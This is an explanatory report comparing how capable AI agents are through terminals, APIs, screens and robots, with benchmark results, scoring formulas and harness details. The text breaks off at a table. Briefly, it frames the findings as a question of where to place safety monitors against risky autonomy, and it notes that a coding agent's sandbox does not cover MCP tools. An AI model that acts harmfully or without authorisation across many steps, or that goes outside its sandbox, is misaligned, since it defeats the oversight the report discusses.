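# Why AI agents are more capable in some interfaces than others, and where to monitor them

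## How a language model acts: terminals, APIs, screens and robots

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it receives an observation, chooses an action and then observes the result. On its own, a language model only turns text, or text and images, into more text. It becomes an agent when other software reads that text and carries out the instructions in it. An agent's interface is the channel through which it observes and acts. This may be a terminal, where the agent types commands and reads their output, or an API, which is a set of named operations that one program offers to others. Some agents use a graphical screen with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, and some control the motors of a robot or vehicle.

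Agents have been much more capable in some of these interfaces than in others. The usual ranking puts terminals and APIs first, screens next and robots last, though some comparisons that hold the task fixed produce a different order. To judge the explanations, we first need to know what an agent receives as input and produces as output in each interface, and what a benchmark score measures.

### The loop

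The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) has a compact notation for the loop. Write oₜ for the observation at step t and aₜ for the action. The history is everything up to that point (the survey also includes any rewards):

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

The agent's policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), is the probability of each possible action given that history. The chosen action moves the environment from its state sₜ to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a new observation oₜ₊₁. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work on Windows computers, this cycle repeats until the agent outputs a marker for "done" or "fail", or runs out of steps. This set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process. It is "partially observable" because the agent receives only a partial view of the state. For example, a screenshot of the front window leaves out whatever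 is happening behind it.

In a language-model agent, the model is the policy. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, explained how this works in the company's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Codex assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are integers representing pieces of text, and produces more tokens. These form either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool. In Bolin's example, the model requests the "shell" tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file. Codex runs the command, appends the request and the printed text to the prompt, and queries the model again.

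The history hₜ is the prompt, and it grows with every step. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when the prompt passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. From then on, the agent acts on this condensed history.

### One meeting, four interfaces

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) compares APIs and screens on the task of scheduling a one-hour meeting for "LLM Agent" in Google Calendar for 4 p.m. on March 8. The same example also works for a terminal, and it shows what a robot lacks.

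When an agent uses an API, its prompt contains each operation's name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The agent outputs a name with the arguments filled in and gets structured text back. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering such operations. According to Google's reference page *Events*, a call to create a calendar event must include a start and an end, while the title is optional. The agent creates the event with that single call, and Google's server returns a record of it.

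The agent can still get the time wrong. The start time needs either a named time zone or an offset from universal time. California's clocks went forward on March 8, 2026, so the right offset for that afternoon is −07:00. An agent that used the winter offset, −08:00, would send a valid call but book the meeting for 5 p.m., an hour late.

In a terminal the agent writes a command instead. One tool for this is gws, which covers Google's office programs and which, according to InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026), is not an officially supported Google product. Following the documentation on Mintlify, the command would be:

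```
gws calendar +insert --summary 'LLM Agent' \
  --start '2026-03-08T16:00:00-07:00' \
  --end '2026-03-08T17:00:00-07:00'
```

The terminal prints the event's details, including the status "confirmed". Underneath, gws makes the same API call as before, but the terminal also lets the agent improvise. For example, the agent could go on to write a script that books twenty meetings, or search the disk for a list of people to invite. An agent with only an API can use only the operations that somebody chose to offer. Coverage is the share of a task's required operations that an interface offers, and it varies even within one tool. The gws shortcut above handles only simple events. For a weekly meeting or a video link, the agent has to use the raw API operation, which gws also exposes.

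Terminals and APIs are text-native, meaning that observations and actions are already text, but graphical interfaces are not. The documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, which lets the company's Claude models operate a desktop, lists 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing. Each click needs pixel coordinates, measured from the top left corner of the screenshot. Booking the meeting this way takes perhaps a dozen actions instead of one. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the browser's icon and clicks on it, at (512, 742) in the documentation's example. It then takes another screenshot, opens the calendar, pages to March, clicks on the 4 p.m. slot, types the title, checks that the end time is 5 p.m., clicks "Save" and checks that the event has appeared.

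Most of those actions depend on visual grounding, which is finding the place in an image that an instruction refers to, such as the "Save" button. The agent also needs to look at the screen again afterwards to check that the action worked, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes continues without checking. Using the screen does avoid the problem with the clocks, because the calendar displays local time and does the conversion itself. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent that can use a screen can operate almost any program, including those that have no API.

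Text and screen interfaces overlap. Many screen agents receive both screenshots and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons and fields on display. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) counts both among a screen agent's ordinary observations.

A robot has no "create event" action, so to add an event to a calendar it would have to press the keys of a laptop or write on a wall calendar with a pen. Robots that follow spoken or written instructions increasingly run on vision-language-action models. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) describes the inputs of such a model as camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's own body, such as joint positions and the forces in its gripper. The output is a series of numbers. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) represents it as a "chunk" of continuous actions, with one row for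 each moment and one column for each dimension of movement. One of the two-armed robots in *D²-VLA* (2026) needs 14 numbers per row, 12 for the arm joints and two for the grippers, and a lower-level control system then turns the numbers into motion.

Typing the nine characters of "LLM Agent" would take a long series of these rows, and the gripper would have to be over the right key each time. An undo command also can't reverse a physical mistake, such as knocking the laptop off the desk. A language model can also control a device indirectly, by calling an API whose operations move motors. What the model sends and receives then looks just like the calendar call.

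### The harness

In each of these cases, a harness (sometimes called a scaffold) stands between the model and the calendar. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that lets a model act as an agent, by processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. In Codex, the harness gives the model a list of tools and instructions on which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, and it shortens the history when it gets too long. It also puts a sandbox around the shell, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach. But Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. Two agents with the same model and the same terminal can therefore differ considerably in what they can access.

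Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that any reported result belongs to a configured system

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates the work. This may look like pedantry, but the harness can move a score a good deal. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

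It is hard to tell why agents do better in one interface than in another, because changing the interface usually changes the harness too, and often the tasks. A gap between scores on a terminal benchmark and a screen benchmark could come from any of these differences.

### Strict and partial scores

Scores also depend on what counts as success. Most agent benchmarks score the final state of the environment, not the agent's own account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the calendar chore, a grader would check for an event with the right title on March 8 from 4 to 5 p.m.

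Suppose the title is right and the hour is wrong. A strict score gives nothing for that, since it counts only tasks in which every check passes. A partial score gives some credit. With n tasks, and a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for each, the formulas in *RSIAgent* (2026) come to this:

partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

strict = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / n

*Harness-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which an agent cleans a file of sales data and the grader divides the work into four modules, with weights that add up to one. Three modules pass, but the fourth, a report with a weight of 0.21, fails, so the task scores 0.79. The score would have been zero if the agent had tampered with a protected file or disclosed sensitive data. If the agent also completes a second task and fails a third completely, its partial score across the three tasks is about 60, while its strict score,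 which counts only complete successes, is 33.

On long tasks, an agent's partial score can be much higher than its full completion rate. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 desktop workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The best agent in its June 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows in full and earned a partial score of 54.8%.

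Strict scores, which count only completed tasks, are lower than partial scores partly because the agent has to pass every checkpoint. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, and the checkpoints were independent (in practice they are not), it would complete the whole task only about a quarter of the time. Longer tasks therefore tend to lower the strict score, and an interface that needs a dozen actions where another needs one gives the agent more chances to fail. The strict score is closer to what an employer would pay for, but the partial score may matter more to someone worried about harm, because an attack that gets halfway can still do damage.

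### Time horizons

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, since one benchmark may simply be easier than another. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a common scale: how long the task takes a skilled person. Their organisation, METR, evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They assembled 170 tasks, from picking out the shell script among four file names (three seconds) to writing custom graphics-processor code that speeds up a trading simulator (eight hours). They timed people on most of them, ran each agent about eight times per task, and marked every run as a success or a failure. To the results they fitted a logistic curve:

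p = σ(β × (log H − log T))

Here p is the agent's probability of success, and T is the average time the task takes people who complete it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = ½. The other two quantities are estimated by fitting the model to data. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When T equals H, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so the time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

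Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours. We need only β to draw the rest of its curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, or 24 minutes, then σ(β × log 5) equals 0.8, so β is about 0.86 (using natural logarithms).

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
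|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

Each doubling of task length divides this agent's odds of success by about 1.8. Success declines gradually and does not drop sharply at two hours. The agent fails some 15-minute tasks and completes some 10-hour ones.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon marks a 50% success rate across tasks of that length, not on each one. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was erratic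 on the rest. Since May 2026, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where agents work by writing code and commands. A two-hour horizon on them does not establish how well agents use screens or robots, and horizons do differ in other domains.

### What needs explaining

Three things could explain why agents are more capable in some interfaces than others. Models that learned mainly from text may act best where everything is already text. Or the interface itself may matter little, and developers have simply trained their models harder on code and tool calls than on screens. For robots, moving objects around may also be a harder problem than anything on a computer, whatever the training. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.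 If the gap comes mainly from training effort, the lag on screens should shrink as soon as developers train harder on them, and a ranking of interfaces from one year would be a poor guide to the next.

That matters for safety because close oversight takes money and attention. A monitor is a person or a model that reviews an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, for signs of harm. It looks mainly for risky autonomy, which means an agent carrying out harmful or unauthorised action over many steps without a person directing each one. If agents are most capable in terminals and APIs, we might expect such behaviour to appear there first. Should monitoring concentrate there, or would that leave the other interfaces unwatched just as agents get good at using them?

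## The case that language models act best through text

The argument for text is that screens add steps to a task. Designers made windows and buttons for human eyes and hands, so an agent that uses them has to interpret an image, decide what to do, and then turn its decision into pixel coordinates. In a terminal, it skips the first and last steps. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) defends this view for business software, arguing that code and API calls keep a task close to the kind of data that models have trained on most. In its strongest form, the view implies that more training on screens would shrink the gap between the two interfaces but not close it, because the extra steps would remain.

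### Interfaces made for models

The idea began partly with *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which argued that language models are a new kind of end user with their own needs, and that the standard Linux shell served them badly. Changing a few lines in the middle of a file took awkward commands that often printed nothing, so the model could not tell what it had done. Yang and colleagues added a small set of simpler commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With GPT-4 Turbo, their agent fixed 18% of the bugs in a 300-task version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from Python projects, compared with 11% using the shell alone.

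Features that help people did not always help the model. One search tool showed matches one at a time, as a code editor does. The agent tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget, and it scored 12%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool. It also did worse when shown a whole file than when shown 100 lines. A model has to process all the irrelevant text that a person can skim past.

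*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) proposed that agents act by writing code. Agents usually requested tools one call at a time, in a fixed format such as JSON. With the paper's method, CodeAct, the model writes a short Python program that can call several tools, and the harness runs it.

Much of SWE-agent's special interface turned out to be temporary. The same team's later agent, *mini-swe-agent*, has only the bash shell as a tool and scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a different subset of the benchmark. The team now thinks that more capable models don't need most of the special interfaces, and SWE-bench runs a leaderboard on which every model uses only bash. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as transitional, in its case because it proposes redesigning software so that machines can call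 it directly.

### Why text could be easier

The simplest reason is that models' training data contains much more code than recordings of people clicking through programs. Wang and colleagues tested whether familiarity with code matters by having 17 models make a single tool call in Python, JSON or plain text. They used a single call so that Python's loops could not help. Eight of the models did best with Python, which is fairly weak support. Several commercial models did well with JSON, perhaps because their developers had trained them on it.

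Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep notes for itself while it worked through tasks on three business platforms. It wrote 25 files of notes about ERPNext, a less common platform, and only two about GitLab, whose API has extensive public documentation. The model seems to have known GitLab's commands already.

Text can also give an agent exact information that a screenshot shows only in part. *StateAct*, which describes an agent that works mainly through code, calls a screenshot a "lossy rendering" of the program's state, because different states can produce the same picture. A spreadsheet cell that displays 3.3 might hold 3.3, 3.3333 or a formula. An agent can read the actual contents from the file, but if it's working from the screen, it has to click on the cell to see them.

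Code also lets a model do more with one action. Wang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks that typically need several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of them when it could write Python and 54% when it requested tools in plain text, and it needed an average of 5.5 turns instead of 7.7. Both formats are text, so the advantage came from being able to write loops and store results for later, which neither a format for single tool calls nor a mouse allows.

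A failed command usually returns a message, such as "file not found" or the line number of a mistake, whereas a click that misses its button may change nothing on the screen. SWE-agent's editor rejected edits that would introduce syntax errors and showed the model the error. Without this check, SWE-agent's score fell from 18% to 15%. In one of Bechard and colleagues' examples, agents had to order an iPad Pro through a company's internal catalogue. The terminal agent got the quotation marks wrong and then sent its request to addresses that did not exist. After reading the errors, it saved the request to a file, tried other addresses and placed the order. The browser agent got confused by the layout of the catalogue page and failed. Still, errors were about equally common in the terminal agent's successful and failed runs, so it generally recovered from individual bad commands and failed for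 other reasons.

The last mechanism is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, so developers need an easy way to grade a very large number of attempts. If the task is to fix a program, they can run the program's tests. Web browsing is harder to grade. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 200 long tasks on live websites, such as planning a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums. They found it too difficult to write grading rules in code for each task, so they used 1,225 written criteria and had a language model judge each one from the run's screenshots and actions. The model agreed with human graders about 92% of the time on a sample they checked.

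Automatic grading is an advantage for coding tasks, but it depends more on the task than on the interface. In the desktop workflows of *OSWorld 2.0*, ordinary code also determines most of the score, with model-based grading contributing only 11.5%. If text is ahead because it is easier to train on, that explanation is hard to distinguish from the rival view that the gap comes from differences in training effort.

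### How errors compound

Several of these mechanisms matter more on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. Its chance of finishing n steps without an error is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 steps, 55% for 30 and 0.2% for 318. Tasks in the original OSWorld take about 30 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on OSWorld 2.0 when it made one tool call per step. Under these assumptions, using a script that takes 10 steps instead of a screen that takes 30 would raise the agent's chance of finishing without an error from 55% to 82%.

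Recovery changes the picture a great deal. Let r be the chance that the agent notices an error and repairs it before it does lasting damage. An error now ruins the task only if the agent fails to repair it, so the chance of success becomes

(1 − 0.02 × (1 − r))ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired (r) | 10 steps | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 55% | 0.2% |
| Half | 90% | 74% | 4% |
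| Nine in ten | 98% | 94% | 53% |

Repairing nine errors in ten helps about as much as cutting the number of steps tenfold. Readable error messages could therefore be worth as much as short scripts, if they really do raise r. (The formula ignores the extra steps that repairs take.)

Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks in those runs, far more than 0.2%. If its steps were 98% reliable, it would have needed to repair about 70% of its errors to do that. It seems more likely that its steps were more reliable and it repaired fewer errors, since every model in the benchmark's analysis spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair.

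Errors also aren't independent. In SWE-agent's runs, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance dropped to 57.2% after one failed edit. Many failures on long tasks aren't slips, and could happen just as easily in a terminal. OSWorld 2.0 attributes them mostly to agents losing track of instructions, missing information that arrives partway through, and guessing when they should have asked the user.

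### CUAWright

*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent test of this view. Its harness is about 3,000 lines of code and gives the model one kind of action, the bash command. By default, the model receives only the text that each command prints. To see the screen, it runs one command to save a screenshot and another to load the image. To click or press keys, it has to run a program such as xdotool. It also has a folder for notes and reusable scripts.

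One OSWorld 2.0 task was to find the cause of an unusually large bill in a mock Amazon cloud account, fix it and report in a team chat. The agent wrote a 37-line script that looks up a button by name in the page's accessibility tree and clicks its centre. It then ran the script 15 more times with different names, and got full marks without taking a screenshot.

On Odysseys, GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% of the tasks through ordinary screen control and 77.5% with CUAWright. Most of the gain came from the hard tasks, where its success rate rose from 3.7% to 69.7%. The average number of steps also rose, from 64 to 76, so the gain didn't come from taking fewer steps. But each step could do more, and the agent could write down what it had found. On Online-Mind2Web, another benchmark on live websites, the screen baseline was already at 83.4%, and CUAWright raised it to 88.1%.

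The OSWorld 2.0 results depend heavily on the model:

| Model and harness | Partial score | Strict score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, published baseline | 47.5% | 13.9% | $16.10 |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 63.2% | 25.7% | $10.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published baseline | 62.7% | 27.3% | $13.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CUAWright | 67.9% | 27.6% | $4.40 |

With GPT-5.5, CUAWright nearly doubled the strict score, which is the share of tasks completed in full. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, it mostly saved money. The cost fell by more than half, even at the model's price before an August discount. The strict score rose by 0.3 points, less than one task, and the partial score rose by about five points.

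Lu and colleagues conclude that a minimal terminal harness is key to better performance, but their comparisons change much more than the interface. They took their baselines from published results, and CUAWright differs from the harnesses behind them in its prompts, its notes folder and how it shortens the history. The OSWorld 2.0 runs covered 105 of the 108 tasks with a limit of 300 steps, while the benchmark's own main results cover all 108 with a limit of 500. On Odysseys, the live websites may have changed between the two sets of runs. The grading also relies on screenshots, so an agent that takes them only on demand gives the judge a different selection.

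On OSWorld 2.0, CUAWright was also improving on an agent that already worked largely through text. According to the benchmark's own analysis, the GPT-5.5 baseline spent 78% of its effort on code, API calls and file operations. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 long tasks that need both screens and code, GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% of tasks in Codex and 53.5% in CUAWright. Both harnesses offer bash, yet their scores differ by 18 points, so the terminal probably doesn't explain all of the 44-point gain on Odysseys.

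Lu and colleagues also ran a test that kept the model and most of the harness the same. They told GPT-5.6 Sol to edit files only through each program's menus and buttons, not by command. Its strict score fell from 27.6% to 15.5%, well below the ordinary baseline. This is better evidence that direct access to files matters, but the agent also lost its notes and saved scripts, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from editing through the screen.

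Screens remained important even in CUAWright, where GPT-5.6 Sol used simulated mouse or keyboard input in 75 of the 105 tasks. StateAct shows how much a little screen use can matter. Its main agent works through code and hands the visual parts to a screen specialist. It needed the specialist in only 28 of 108 tasks and for 1.1% of its steps. With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 61.6%, against 54.8% for the same model working from screenshots. Without the specialist, the score fell to 45.9%, below the screenshot-only result.

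### Business software

Bechard and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow tested agents with three interfaces on 729 office tasks in GitLab, ERPNext and ServiceNow's own platform. One agent had a terminal and wrote its own API requests. Another had a web browser and saw screenshots and a text outline of each page. The third had a catalogue of ready-made operations from publicly available MCP servers. Each model used all three interfaces, and code checked the final state of the platform. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task.

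| Model | MCP catalogue | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 31.9% ($0.03) | 34.8% ($0.21) | 54.5% ($0.06) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.4% ($0.01) | 25.0% ($0.20) | 46.1% ($0.04) |

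For three of the four frontier models, the terminal and the browser came out about level on success, and the terminal was much cheaper. The two small open models at the bottom did about 20 points better in the terminal. So text does seem to be easier, in the sense that a weaker model can manage it, but the strongest models have mostly caught up in the browser. (The text outline will have helped them, so this says less about agents that work from pixels alone.)

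The MCP results don't fit this view well, because MCP agents also work entirely through text and they did worst of all. Much of the reason is that their tools didn't cover the whole platform. ServiceNow's catalogue had 83 operations but lacked ones that 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed, and the operations it did have often let the agent set only some of the fields. Bechard and colleagues then replaced the catalogue with a single general operation that could send any request to the platform's API. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 32.9% to 73.5%, slightly better than in the terminal, at a cost of $0.15 per task.

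The terminal could also mislead agents about the program's state. Ten of the tasks required a ServiceNow feature that lets an administrator act as another user. The browser agents succeeded 95% of the time, with a couple of clicks, while the terminal agents never succeeded. They found what looked like the right address and received a reply indicating success, but nothing had changed, because the feature depends on cookies stored in the browser.

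With Sonnet, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. An agent with both interfaces should therefore do better, and Opus did, scoring 83.0% on ServiceNow against 79.1% with the terminal alone. Sonnet gained nothing, partly because it used the browser for filtering and sorting jobs that the terminal handles in a few calls. These results come from fairly simple work, since most of the tasks take only a handful of API calls on one platform.

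### Phones

People normally operate Android phones by touch, but Android runs on Linux, and developers can also control it from a terminal through a program called the Android Debug Bridge. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents this access but no view of the screen. In their example, an agent that works through the screen needs seven steps to delete a video. A coding agent needs three commands: one to list the files, one to delete the right file, and one to list them again to check.

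On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% through the command line, while the best screen agent that Gu and colleagues ran themselves completed 69.3%. On the longer tasks of MobileWorld, the scores were 51.9% through the command line and 43.2% through the screen. Gu and colleagues describe the interface as the main variable, but the models differed too. The command-line agents used large commercial models, while the screen agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, two of which had special training on phones. An open model reportedly reached 77.6% on AndroidWorld through the screen, though Gu and colleagues could not reproduce that result. They also found no command-line solution for 13 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks, such as copying text from a photographed receipt or drawing freehand.

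The gap was much larger on another 45 tasks that Gu and colleagues wrote to show what commands can do. For example, the agent had to delete every file of a certain type, or say whether anyone sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. The command agents completed 61% to 69% of these tasks, and the screen agents completed 22% to 33%.

That result isn't a general measure of how much better agents are with commands, because Gu and colleagues chose tasks that are poorly suited to touchscreens and confirmed that each could be solved by command. The command agents also took fewer steps, averaging 10.7 to the screen agents' 18.6, but that would explain only part of the gap. If each step were 98% reliable, those step counts would produce success rates of 81% and 69%, a gap of 12 points, while the actual gap between the averages was about 38. Much of the rest probably comes from what each interface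 can reach, since some of the tasks ask about things that no app displays.

Commands can also help an agent that keeps using the screen. *PhoneCLI* (2026) describes a set of commands that can be added to an existing screen agent. With these commands, a general-purpose model scored 63.0% on a set of Android tasks, higher than any model in the comparison that was specially trained to control screens. Where the commands no longer raised the success rate, they still made the agent cheaper to run.

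## The case that training, not the interface, sets the gap

Over the past two years, developers have trained their models heavily on screens, and on some tasks the gap between screens and text has almost disappeared. Supporters of the training view conclude that screens are not inherently harder than text for language models. They argue that models got good at terminals first because developers had a lot of code to train them on and an easy way to reward success, and that models can become as good at any other interface if developers put in the same work.

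Aggarwal and Welleck make a strong version of this case in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026). In 2025 they had measured a gap of more than 36 points in favour of text. They now treat screens and APIs as two ways of operating the same software, and they expect a sufficiently capable agent to succeed equally often with either, though perhaps not at the same cost.

### How models learned to use a screen

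Early screen agents had trouble clicking the right spot. A screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million places to click, and a button of 60 by 30 pixels covers less than 0.2% of them. A model that was never trained on screen coordinates is unlikely to have learned to match a spot in an image to a pair of numbers.

Developers found two ways around this. With Set-of-Marks, the harness draws a numbered label on every button, link and text field before the model sees the screenshot. The model answers "click 14", and the harness looks up where element 14 is. The model only has to choose a label, but the harness has to know where the elements are, and many programs don't expose that information. To get it, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *Programming with Pixels*, modified the source code of Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The second way was to add a separate grounding model. The main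 model describes its target, such as "the blue Save button", and the grounding model returns the coordinates.

Labels on screen elements helped agents only with pointing. In *Programming with Pixels*, agents that had the labels still chose the wrong elements, so part of their difficulty was understanding the screen.

According to Aggarwal and Welleck, both workarounds became unnecessary once models had enough practice at visual grounding. Developers can create practice material from huge numbers of pages without paying anyone to label them, because the browser already has the name and position of every button it draws. For a calendar page, a script can save a screenshot along with a record that "Save" fills the rectangle from (900, 120) to (960, 150), which makes (930, 135) a correct click. The model learns to write "930, 135" as ordinary text, with the same tokens it uses for any other number,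 so one model can both write code and click.

Grounding teaches a model where to click but not what to click next in a long task, so developers turned to reinforcement learning for that. An agent that learns by trial and error will delete files and send messages to the wrong people, so it needs applications "it can act on, break and reset" (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Echoverse*). The applications that matter most require logins and keep a record of what users have done, so developers build imitations of them.

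Microsoft's page on *Echoverse* calls the unit of training a "world", which combines an application, a set of tasks and a verifier that grades the outcome. Automated pipelines now produce hundreds of environments and thousands of checkable tasks. Pandya and colleagues argue that the contents of each environment have become the bottleneck. For instance, it helps if an environment makes the agent practise the interaction it keeps failing.

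Someone also has to choose which software to imitate, and on the training view that choice determines where agents will be competent. *Gym-Anything*, by Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), estimates the economic value of the work that people do with each program. For every occupation, it multiplies four quantities and then adds up the results:

value of a program = Σ (value of the occupation × share of work done on computers × share of that work in this type of software × the program's share within its type)

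If accountants' work is worth $100 billion a year, 60% of it happens on computers, 30% of that is in spreadsheets, and one program has half of the spreadsheet work, then accountants add $9 billion to that program's value. The project's search found about 16,600 programs, but only about 3,400 passed a filter for software that is free, has a graphical interface, runs on the researchers' own machines and needs no special hardware. If competence depends on training, agents should be weaker in expensive or specialised software, at least until someone builds a good imitation of it.

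In the most recent stage of training, developers work on speed. They can reward an agent for finishing sooner as well as for succeeding, or build a harness that mixes quick actions with slower planning. Aggarwal and Welleck's harness lets the model send up to 16 keyboard and mouse inputs before it gets the next screenshot.

### Programming with Pixels

Aggarwal and Welleck's 2025 experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it measured the gap when screen training had barely begun. Agents worked inside Visual Studio Code on 300 tasks, 20 from each of 15 collections, with at most 20 steps per task. The tasks included fixing bugs, rebuilding a web page from a picture, proving theorems and changing the editor's settings. The agents had only a mouse and keyboard in one condition, and could also edit files and run shell commands directly in the other.

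Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the five 2024 models, scored 10.2% with mouse and keyboard and 46.8% with the commands added. GPT-4o went from 5.3% to 32.3%. The screen agents made very basic mistakes. They typed code into the search bar, and they couldn't fix indentation they had gotten wrong.

Aggarwal and Welleck's 2026 version of *Programming with Pixels*, which appeared at the ICLR conference, added newer models and slightly revised the tasks. The results for three generations of Claude were:

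| Model | Mouse and keyboard | With file and shell commands | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 10.5% | 45.5% | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 17.7% | 49.4% | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 22.9% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

(The paper also gives 22.3% as Sonnet 4's screen score, which would make the gap 28.4 points.)

In seven months the screen score more than doubled, while the score with commands rose by only five points. Better programming ability should have raised both scores, so most of the screen agent's improvement probably came from handling the screen better. But Anthropic changed many things between these models, not only the screen training. The gap was also closing by only about one point a month, and at that rate it would have lasted until the summer of 2027.

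The breakdown by task type better supports the training view. Forty of the 300 tasks involved the editor itself or jobs such as refactoring and profiling, where the agent could often use the editor's built-in tools. On these, direct commands gave Claude no advantage. Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with the screen alone and 38.3% with commands.

GUI-Owl-32B, an open model specialised for screen use, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these 40 tasks and scored zero on everything else. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, another open model with screen training, scored 37.5%, while GPT-4o scored 10.0% even with numbered labels. The Qwen model is newer than GPT-4o, which may explain some of that difference. Still, screen training seems to have taught these models to use the screen while doing little for their programming.

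Sometimes an agent already had the skill and didn't use it. Claude succeeded 25% of the time on refactoring tasks, such as renaming a function throughout a project. With the same model and screen, it succeeded 75% of the time when Aggarwal and Welleck told it to use the editor's own tools for renaming and moving.

The results on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, are harder to attribute to a lack of programming knowledge. Agents with file commands solved all of the sampled exercises, while agents with only the screen solved 25%, even though they only had to type a few lines into an editor. A supporter of the training view would reply that the editor was unfamiliar, and Aggarwal and Welleck do suggest that training data for screen agents may not have covered programs with such crowded interfaces. Some of the overall gap may also reflect the 20-step limit, which hurts whichever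 agent needs more actions.

### The same operations by screen and by API

For the November 2026 paper, Aggarwal and Welleck built software for four visual tasks and gave agents the same operations through either a screen or a text API. Each comparison used the same Gemini Flash model and task inputs. In VLNVerse, the agent moves through a 3D building to a place described in words. In DialNav, it finds its way by exchanging messages with a guide. In OpenSUN3D, it marks the part of a scanned room that someone would touch to do something, such as a drawer handle, and in MeViSv2-Text, it picks out objects in a video from a description of how they move.

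| Task | What the score measures | API | Screen | Screen minus API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
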